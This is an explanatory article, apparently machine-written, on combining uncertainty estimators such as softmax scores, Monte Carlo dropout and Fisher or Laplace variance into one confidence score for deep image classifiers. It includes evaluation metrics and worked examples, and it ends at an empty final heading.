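# Combining several uncertainty estimators into one confidence score for deep image classifiers

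## What a confidence score is for and how it is judged

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or dog, tumour or healthy tissue, or the thousand object categories in ImageNet. A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that learns this task from labelled examples. It can be very accurate on images like those in its training data, but the predicted label alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A confidence score is a number, given for each image, that helps a user or a larger system decide how far to trust the prediction. An uncertainty score is a confidence score with the sign reversed.

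Many procedures, called estimators, compute an uncertainty score from a trained network and an image. Monte Carlo dropout switches parts of the network off at random and measures how much the prediction changes. Fisher information measures how well the training data determine the network's parameters, and Gaussian-process variance measures how far an image lies from the training data. Since these estimators measure different things, it is natural to try fusion, which is any rule that turns several uncertainty scores for one image into a single score. Whether fusion helps depends on what the score is for and how one measures success.

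### From features to probabilities

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which summarise edges, textures and shapes. The last layer then takes a different weighted sum of the features for each class. The result for class $k$ is its logit, $z_k$, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

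$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 5, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse. The largest of these, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MSP is the usual baseline confidence score, partly because the classifier computes it anyway.

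These numbers need not match how often the classifier is right. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so doubling all three raises the probability of cat to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed classes, so even a photograph of a toaster gets probabilities for cat, dog and horse that sum to 1. Training also tends to make the network overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising the probabilities it gives to those answers.

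Moving far from the training data does not lower the top probability either. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Such networks are piecewise linear, so along a straight path out of the data the gaps between logits eventually grow in proportion to the distance, and the top probability almost always approaches one.

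*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established MSP as the baseline, but also showed that it can be a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, another classifier's wrong predictions had a mean MSP of 80%. MSP still ranked the CIFAR-10 predictions well, with a random correct prediction outscoring a random wrong one about 93% of the time.

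Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities instead of the largest one:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally probable. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the second has higher entropy (1.04 versus 0.69, using natural logarithms). The two scores often rank images almost identically because a well-trained classifier puts most of its probability on one or two classes.

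### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose a classifier has been trained only on photographs of cats and dogs. If a new photograph is so blurred that a person could not tell which animal it shows, the uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from ambiguity in the image or its label, and more training data would not remove it. The uncertainty about a sharp photograph of a screwdriver is epistemic. It comes from what the model has not learned, in this case screwdrivers, and more data could reduce it.

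Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, tie the distinction to a factorisation of the training distribution:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The first factor is the probability of a label given the image, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how typical the image is, which the paper connects with epistemic uncertainty. This reading is slightly narrow, because a model can also lack knowledge when its parameters are poorly determined, even if the image looks ordinary. Dropout and Fisher information are meant to measure this uncertainty about the parameters more than how typical the image is.

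Softmax outputs reflect only the first factor. A blurred cat should give something near (0.5, 0.5), but the screwdriver may well give (0.99, 0.01), and both MSP and entropy would then indicate high confidence. This is the main reason to add a second estimator.

### Four jobs for one number

Misclassification detection means ranking predictions so that wrong ones receive higher uncertainty than right ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying images from a source or class absent from the training data. In selective prediction, the system answers only when the score passes a threshold and sends the rest to a person or a slower model. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A score may also need to be a calibrated probability, meaning that it matches the observed frequency of correct predictions. In the example Guo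 and colleagues give, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) shows that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images is a different task from detecting wrong answers. Suppose a classifier separates apes from bears, and it correctly labels an ape whose breed was missing from the training set. An OOD detector may earn credit for flagging the image, but a selective predictor that rejects it discards a correct answer. Now suppose the classifier labels an ordinary bear as an ape. The standard OOD test favors a score that marks the image as normal, which it is, even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

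Ranking is enough for every job except the last. If a score sorts images well, one can use a held-out set (images not used in training) to choose a threshold that rejects the least confident 20% or keeps errors below 5%, without treating the score as a probability. Calibration matters when a doctor takes a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being correct, or when a later calculation multiplies the score by a cost.

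### Measuring the result

The most common ranking measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. The bad cases are errors in misclassification detection and OOD images in OOD detection. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

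A toy example with five images makes the arithmetic visible:

| Image | MSP | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right |
| B | 0.98 | right |
| C | 0.96 | wrong |
| D | 0.95 | right |
| E | 0.91 | wrong |

Pairing each of the three right predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. MSP scores the right prediction higher than the wrong one in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

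Expected calibration error (ECE) asks about the values instead of the order. One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten bins of equal width, all five images fall between 0.9 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.958 and their accuracy is 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.358. The score ranks well but is badly calibrated. Giving every image a confidence of 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 because all the scores would tie.

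Rescaling a single score without changing its order does not change its AUROC. When two scores are added, however, their units affect the ranking, because the score with the larger spread will dominate the sum.

A miscalibrated classifier can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the deeper networks of their time were more confident than accurate. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer models were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time on ImageNet but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out images, cut the ECE to 0.016.

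The usual summary metric for selective prediction is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all levels of coverage. Accepting the images in the toy example one at a time, from most to least confident, gives running error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.197. Swapping C and D would lower the average to 0.13, the best any score could achieve with this classifier, because two of its five answers are wrong regardless of the order.

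AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the score, whereas AUROC depends only on the ranking. This matters for methods that use dropout, because averaging over dropout runs can change the predicted labels, and with them the set of errors to detect. Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the MSP averaged over dropout runs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged MSP had a better AURC on both datasets, with 0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100 and a very small lead on CIFAR-10.

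*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC puts too much weight on errors near the top of the ranking. In the toy example, moving one error from fourth place in the best order up to first takes three steps, which add 0.067, 0.10 and 0.20 to the AURC. The paper proposes a measure called AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of the number of accepted ones, so each step adds the same amount, here 0.04. In the paper's benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the order of the methods on five of six datasets, which is a reason for caution about small differences in AURC.

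Rounding can also make the MSP baseline look worse than it is. When MSP is very close to one, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly one, so images that should have different ranks tie. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. If a fused score beats MSP by a few points, the difference may therefore come only from rounding.

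Current practice is to report performance on each job separately, as Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) do in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for this kind of testing, because a change that helps with one job can hurt another. In their results, temperature scaling of an ensemble of three vision transformers cut its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.01 and barely changed its AURC (4.44% to 4.41%), but lowered its AUROC for detecting images from unrelated datasets from 92.1% to 91.2%.

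### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the images seen in training and those seen in use. It covers situations that call for different behaviour. The simplest is corruption, where the pictures are of the same kind but have added noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. With a new source, the classes stay the same but look different, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a wildlife camera photographs an unfamiliar breed. In both situations a correct answer exists and the classifier may still give it, so a good score should rise only as errors become more likely.

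When an image belongs to a new class, none of the classifier's possible answers is correct, so the score should always be high. Researchers divide these images into near cases, where a new object appears in a familiar setting, and far cases, where everything about the image is unfamiliar, such as a house number given to a classifier of animals. Far cases are generally easier to detect, so a method tested only on them may get good results for that reason.

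### Three views on merging scores

No published study appears to combine exactly dropout, Fisher information and Gaussian-process variance for image classification. Arguments for and against doing so therefore rely on studies of similar combinations, mostly of softmax scores with some measure of distance.

One approach is to put the scores on a common scale and take a weighted sum. The appeal, as Gogulapati (2026) describes it in *ShiftGuard*, is that output-layer scores and feature distances capture different information, so a small model fitted on both should rank errors better and accept more predictions at the same error rate. A handful of weights is also easy to fit and inspect.

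Others propose combining the scores non-linearly, because the right response to one score can depend on its size and on the other scores. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz criticise the common rule of rejecting an image whenever its epistemic score passes a threshold and otherwise ignoring that score. They instead transform the score with a learned curve and use the result as the logit of an extra "none of these" class, in the same softmax as the other classes.

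The last view is that it is better to keep one well-chosen score and spend the effort elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues found that no method they tested beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. In Gogulapati's own experiment, adding a distance score to MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881, though the experiment used only one small network and clean images from one dataset.

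Much of the dispute is about whether the scores carry different information. Gogulapati's MSP and entropy had AUROCs of 0.9230 and 0.9233, and combining them gave 0.9235, as one would expect from two versions of the same measurement. Scores with different names don't necessarily carry different information. Jaeger and colleagues compared dropout-based scores that in theory measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the epistemic score did not show the expected advantage on shifted images.

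The views also differ on whether the weights can be set without shifted data. Held-out images normally come from the same source as the training images, and the shift that will occur in use is unknown. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that calibration research long focused on this same-source setting. Hekler and colleagues found that corrections fitted on clean images help less as the shift grows and can eventually do harm. Fusion weights, though not calibration corrections, are parameters fitted in the same way and face the same risk.

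It also matters whether a gain on clean images holds under distribution shift. Distance-based scores work best on new classes that are very different from the training classes, and less well on corrupted images and images from new sources. A fused score could therefore inherit this strength or weakness, depending on the images it is given.

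## Monte Carlo dropout as an uncertainty estimate

Monte Carlo dropout scores an image by how much the prediction changes when random parts of the network are switched off. It is popular partly because it needs no second network or extra labels. Researchers disagree about whether this score measures what the model has not learned, which affects what dropout can add to a combined confidence score.

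### From training trick to estimator

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate, and divides the other outputs by $1-r$ so that the average output stays the same. It draws a new random pattern of zeros, called a mask, for every image and every run. Because any unit may be zeroed, the network learns not to depend too heavily on a single one.

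Developers normally switch dropout off after training, so the network gives one fixed prediction per image. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The procedure for one image is then:

1. Draw a random mask, run the network and record its softmax probabilities. This is one pass.
2. Repeat until there are $T$ lists of probabilities.
3. Average the lists to get the prediction.
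4. Measure how much the lists differ.

If $p_k^{(t)}$ is the probability of class $k$ on pass $t$, the average and the predictive variance are

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}, \qquad v_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_k^{(t)} - \bar p_k\bigr)^2$$

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this variance as the epistemic uncertainty of a two-class classifier that separates real astronomical detections from image artefacts. With many classes there is a separate variance for each, so it is often more convenient to use mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single passes:

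$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\bigl(p^{(t)}\bigr)$$

Three two-class images with two passes each show how the measures differ:

| Passes | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |

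The last two images have the same average prediction, so they also have the same MSP and predictive entropy. Every pass gives the middle image even odds, as one would expect for a blurred photograph that could show either animal. For the last image, each pass strongly favours one class, but which class varies between passes. The average entropy is usually interpreted as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the mutual information as the epistemic part.

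In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) report an objection to this reading from earlier work, which is that the split treats the average over the sampled networks as the true Bayesian prediction. If every pass gives the same confident but wrong prediction, the mutual information is zero even if the model has learned little about the image.

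More passes make the estimates less noisy but take more compute. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average. With too few passes, the estimated mutual information is too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss some of the disagreement between passes. The passes can run in parallel, and if the only dropout is just before the last layer, the earlier layers need to run only once.

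Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method with LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each version, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7 as the digit turned. For the intermediate rotations, the logits of the competing classes overlapped across passes, and the softmax output could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A single pass could therefore have classified an image as a 5 with high confidence even though the passes disagreed widely.

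### What makes the passes disagree

A simple case shows where the spread comes from. Suppose there are two classes and dropout acts only on the features that enter the last layer. The gap between the two logits is then a sum of contributions $c_i$, each equal to one feature times the difference between its weights for the two classes (leaving out the constant term). On each pass, a contribution either vanishes or grows by a factor of $1/(1-r)$. The variance of the gap over many passes is

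$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i c_i^2$$

Dropout can provide information that MSP lacks. For example, four features might contribute 1, 1, 1 and 1 to the logit gap between two classes for one image, and 6, 2, −2 and −2 for another. Without dropout, both images have a gap of 4 and an MSP of 0.982. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance of the gap is 4 for the first image and 48 for the second. Because the second prediction depends mostly on one feature, 4 of the 16 possible masks switch it to the other class, while none do so for the first.

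The formula doesn't include the number of training images or the distance from the new image to the nearest of them. Both can affect the result indirectly, through the network's learned weights and features, but nothing guarantees a larger spread for an unfamiliar image. The formula does include the dropout rate, and with the same weights, a rate of 0.5 gives nine times the variance of a rate of 0.1.

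### The argument that dropout is Bayesian

Gal and Ghahramani's case for treating the spread as epistemic uncertainty rests on Bayesian inference. One starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's possible weights, and uses the training data $D$ to update it to a posterior. The prediction then averages over all possible weights $\omega$ in proportion to their posterior probability:

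$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

This integral is intractable for a deep network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

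$$-\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

where the first term rewards a good fit to the training labels and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose a $q$ that imitates dropout, in which each column of a weight matrix is either the learned column or all zeros. The ordinary classification loss under dropout, with one random mask per training image, estimates the first term. The second term is approximately weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that most developers already use. Ordinary dropout training therefore fits $q$. Each pass at test time draws one network from $q$, and the average over passes approximates the integral.

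The model behind this posterior is a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its covariance function sets how similar the outputs should be for any two inputs. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the next. Gal and Ghahramani approximate each covariance function with a finite number of random features, which turns each layer of the process into a layer of hidden units with random weights. The link to Gaussian processes is attractive because they can give larger uncertainty away from their training data.

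The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights and a Gaussian prior. It also ties the weight decay $\lambda$ to the size of the training set. For classification, the relation is

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $l$ is the prior length-scale, a setting that expresses how smooth the function should be. Keeping the same prior while doubling the data therefore requires halving the weight decay. In practice, people often apply dropout to only a few layers. Gal and Ghahramani did so themselves in the digit example, where the earlier layers had fixed weights and so could not contribute to the spread.

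Their main quantitative evidence comes from ten regression datasets, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. Dropout gave a better test log-likelihood (the log of the probability that a model assigns to the true answers) than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten. But log-likelihood also depends on the accuracy of the average predictions and on a constant noise level, which they tuned on validation data. A good log-likelihood therefore does not establish that the spread is larger where the network's errors are larger.

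### Objections to the Bayesian reading

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. If every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand and the coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the posterior for its bias has a standard deviation of about 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is about 0.014. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that dropout's approximate posterior need not narrow. Training minimises an average loss, and repeating every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of predictions across dropout passes also stay the same.

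The authors call this result "somewhat contrived", and they hold the weight decay fixed, whereas the Bayesian derivation would reduce it for the larger dataset, which could change the weights and therefore the spread. The dropout rate would still be the same, though, and ordinary dropout training does not adjust it to the amount of data.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the distribution $q$. If dropout can switch off $P$ weights independently, $q$ consists of at most $2^P$ separate points, each a copy of the learned weights with some set to zero. The positions of these points come from masking the learned weights and do not show which other weights would also fit the data. The dropout rate, which the user usually picks to maximise a measure such as accuracy, determines the probability of each point. At a rate of 0 all the probability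 is on the learned weights, and at a rate of 1 it is all on zero weights. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout is better understood as a change to the model that adds a prior favouring sparse networks and then samples the masks from that prior without fitting them to the data.

One test of whether dropout approximates the posterior used a regression problem with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. None of the 1,024 possible dropout networks matched the true one, so dropout gave the true network zero probability, and dropout's KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Simple Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2. This result is a strong objection to calling dropout a close approximation of the posterior, but a weaker one to using it as a confidence score, because a score only has to rank images well and any finite set of networks,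 including an ensemble of separately trained ones, would fail the same test.

Some evidence also suggests that the dropout rate matters less than the formula for a fixed set of weights implies. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a series of about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The network with the higher rate had a larger spread early in training, but the two spreads were almost indistinguishable by the end. Training at a higher rate favors smaller individual contributions, which can offset the extra noise. The comparison covered a single small regression problem and used networks with tanh, a smooth activation function.

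### A direct test away from the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, examined whether the spread grows where training data are missing. They generated noisy points from a known one-dimensional curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the training data. They fitted a dropout network, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network to training sets of 15, 50 and 150 points. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For the Bayesian neural network, they sampled the weights from an approximate posterior.

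The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's spread stayed roughly constant across the range, and was sometimes smaller away from the data than near it. More noise in the training data widened the dropout intervals but did not make them wider in the gap. Repeating the experiment with different random starting weights changed the fitted curve but not this behaviour.

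A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The models were trained on points outside a circle and tested inside it, where the true surface had ripples absent from the training data. The Gaussian process gave higher uncertainty inside the circle, but dropout's spread was the same inside and outside, even though its errors inside were large.

This seems to conflict with Gal and Ghahramani, who found that the spread increased far from the carbon dioxide data in networks with rectified linear units, though it stayed bounded with tanh. A possible explanation, based on the variance formula, is that the spread follows the size of the features more than the distance from the training data. The outputs of rectified linear units can keep growing as an input moves outwards, which increases the spread, but inside a gap in the data they need not be any larger than on either side.

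Far from the data, each pass of a classifier almost always becomes nearly certain of one class, as a single network does in the analysis by Hein and colleagues. If all the passes predict the same class, the mutual information falls towards zero even though the spread of the logits keeps growing.

Djupskås and colleagues used small synthetic regression problems with one dropout rate, and they write that dropout needs further experiments before anyone can fully reject it. Their results don't show how well dropout ranks the errors of an image classifier, but they do weaken the case for assuming that it detects unfamiliar images merely because of its link to Gaussian processes. They also found a partial remedy, which was to combine dropout networks trained from different random starts. The uncertainty then rose in the gap in the training data, because the networks disagreed most there. But training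 several networks removes much of dropout's computational advantage.

Dropout's value in a fused score also depends on how much it adds to the other measures. Gillis and colleagues ran 100 dropout passes on CIFAR-10 and compared several measures, including predictive entropy, average entropy and mutual information. In these preliminary results, the measures agreed on roughly the 1,500 most uncertain of the 10,000 test images. Combining several measures from the same passes may therefore add little.

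### Tuning and adapting the rate

Defenders of the method can argue that a poor spread often reflects a poorly chosen dropout rate. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that most applications set the rate arbitrarily, often at 0.5, or search over a grid of values. However, a search may select for accuracy, and the most accurate rate does not necessarily give the most useful spread. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the authors chose 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy.

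*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) replaces the on-or-off masks with a continuous approximation, so that training can adjust the dropout rate along with the weights. The rate can now depend on the data, which partly answers the criticism from Osband and colleagues. They acknowledge the improvement but point out that there is no guarantee of how closely the method approximates exact Bayesian inference.

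*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) combines automated searches for the dropout rate and other settings with an entropy term in the training loss. The paper reports average gains of 2–3% in accuracy and in "uncertainty accuracy", the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. On a synthetic dataset of two noisy circles, the best search cut the expected calibration error from 7.2% to 3.4% at the lowest noise level without changing accuracy.

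These gains are hard to attribute to the dropout rate because, at the same noise level, the new loss alone had already reduced the calibration error to 5.4%, and the searches could also change the number of units. In the loss as published, the entropy term pushes the network towards confidence on every training image, whether its answer is right or wrong. The results also varied with the search algorithm. At the highest noise level, uncertainty accuracy rose from 73.5% to 85.5% with one algorithm but only to 76.5% with another.

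*Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) adapts the dropout rate to each layer and each image after training, without labels. It applies dropout to a layer and estimates how much information the layer's output has lost. It lowers the rate if the information loss exceeds a chosen threshold, raises it if the loss is too small, and repeats this up to 30 times before moving to the next layer. The network then makes its usual stochastic forward passes with the adjusted rates.

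The authors tested Rate-In on three sets of medical images with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They measured the accuracy of the accepted predictions averaged over all rejection rates, or AUARC, for which higher is better:

| Dataset | Accuracy without dropout | Setting | Fixed rate: accuracy (AUARC) | Rate-In: accuracy (AUARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.68 (0.84) |
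| Kidney tissue | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.09 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.59) |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.88 (0.97) |
| Blood cells | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.96 (0.99) |

Much of Rate-In's advantage seems to come from reducing the classifier's accuracy less. AUARC, like AURC, depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking, and a fixed rate of 0.05 reduced accuracy on kidney tissue by 15 percentage points. On blood cells, where both methods kept almost all of the accuracy, their AUARC was the same. The setting is also not equivalent in the two columns, because it is a dropout rate for the fixed method and an information-loss threshold for Rate-In. A lower fixed rate might have recovered some of the difference.

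Rate-In also moves further from the Bayesian argument, which requires the network to train with the same dropout distribution used at test time. Its experiments add dropout layers to networks that were already trained. For the network without dropout, the main results report only accuracy, so they don't show whether the adapted spread ranks errors better than that network's own MSP, which needs a single pass.

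## Fisher information as an uncertainty estimate

Fisher information measures how strongly data determine a model's parameters, so an uncertainty score based on it can take the amount of training data into account. The spread of predictions under dropout, by contrast, depends on a dropout rate that the user picks and need not shrink as training data increase.

The coin used earlier to illustrate a posterior is the simplest case. If the probability of heads is $\theta$, each toss has Fisher information $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, and the information from separate tosses adds up. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the estimate of $\theta$ is 0.7 and the total information is 10/0.21, or about 47.6. The inverse of this total approximates the posterior variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.145, close to the exact value of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the approximate and exact values are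 almost identical.

### The matrix for a classifier

A neural network has many parameters, so its Fisher information is a matrix. For a classifier with weights $w$, the log-likelihood $\log p(y \mid x, w)$ is the log of the probability it gives to class $y$. The gradient of the log-likelihood lists how fast it changes as each weight changes. The Fisher information matrix for an image $x$ is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself:

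$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, w)}\bigl[\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)\, \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)^\top\bigr]$$

The outer product is a matrix of the products of every pair of entries in the gradient, so $F$ has one row and one column per weight. The expectation averages over the classes, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities, so computing it requires no label.

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights move slightly. For a small step $d$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$. If a step hardly changes the predictions on the training images, the training data provide little evidence about whether the weights should move that way.

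Two scores based on this matrix are easy to confuse. The first is the size of the matrix at the test image, which can be measured by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The second is the variance of the network's outputs, calculated from the inverse of the matrix's sum over the training images.

### The Fisher trace at the test image

The trace is the expected squared length of the gradient. For the last layer it has a simple formula. Let $h$ be the feature vector and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, so that the logit is $z_k = w_k^\top h$ (leaving out the constant term). The log-likelihood of class $y$ is $z_y - \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$, and its gradient with respect to $w_k$ is

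$$\nabla_{w_k} \log p_y = (\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k)\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is one if $y=k$ and zero otherwise. Adding the squared lengths over all classes gives

$$\sum_k (\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_k)^2\,\|h\|^2 = \Bigl(1 - 2p_y + \sum_k p_k^2\Bigr)\|h\|^2$$

Averaging over $y$ turns $-2p_y$ into $-2\sum_k p_k^2$, so

$$\text{Tr}\,F(x) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Bigr)\|h\|^2$$

With $\|h\|^2 = 100$, the trace is 50 when the prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and about 2 when it is (0.99, 0.01). The first factor behaves much like predictive entropy, so the trace stays low on a confident mistake. If the classifier labels a screwdriver as a cat with 99% probability, the trace gives it a low uncertainty score, as MSP does. The last-layer trace can add information to the softmax probabilities only through the length of the feature vector.

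The problem remains when earlier layers are included. The matrix for the whole network is $J^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where the Jacobian $J$ records how fast each logit changes with each weight. The middle factor still approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty.

### The Laplace variance of the outputs

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Near its peak, the log of the posterior resembles an upside-down bowl, and the more sharply the bowl curves, the narrower the Gaussian. For a well-trained network, the curvature due to the data is approximately the sum of the training images' Fisher matrices. The covariance of the weights is then

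$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_n F(x_n) + \tau I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

where $\tau$ is the prior precision, the inverse of the variance each weight has before training. It corresponds to the weight decay used in training. To first order, the covariance of the logits for a new image is

$$\text{Cov}(z) \approx J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$$

In the last layer, the derivative of a logit with respect to its own weights is $h$. The formula does not use the softmax probabilities of the test image, so this variance can be large even when the prediction is confident.

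Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two features. Its 1,000 training images have features (10, 0) for cats and (−10, 0) for dogs, and it gives each correct class a probability of 0.99. Since the second feature is always zero, the data say nothing about its weights. Weight decay has pulled them to zero, and they keep their prior variance, which is 1 in this example. Now compare a familiar image with one that has the same first feature but an unfamiliar second one:

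| Features | Prediction | Fisher trace | Variance of the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| (10, 5) | (0.99, 0.01) | 2.5 | 50.1 |

The two images have identical predictions and nearly identical traces. But for the unfamiliar image, the logit gap depends on two weights for the second feature, one per class, which add $2 \times 5^2 = 50$ to its variance. With 10,000 training images of the same kind, the variance would fall to about 0.01 for the familiar image but stay at about 50 for the unfamiliar one. An epistemic score should behave this way, because more training images of cats and dogs do not teach the network about screwdrivers.

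Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2023) show in *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* that each training image's contribution to the Fisher matrix is weighted by $p(1-p)$, so images that the network classifies with near certainty contribute almost nothing. If the classifier in the example gave every training image a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the variance for the familiar image would rise from 0.1 to about 9.5. Training tends to push these probabilities towards one, so the approximation's score can depend heavily on the choice of prior.

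The Gaussian also describes only weights near one trained solution, although very different weights might fit the data equally well. Malmström and colleagues address this by training several networks and making a Laplace approximation around each, but this loses the convenience of working with a single network.

### A score that combines the two

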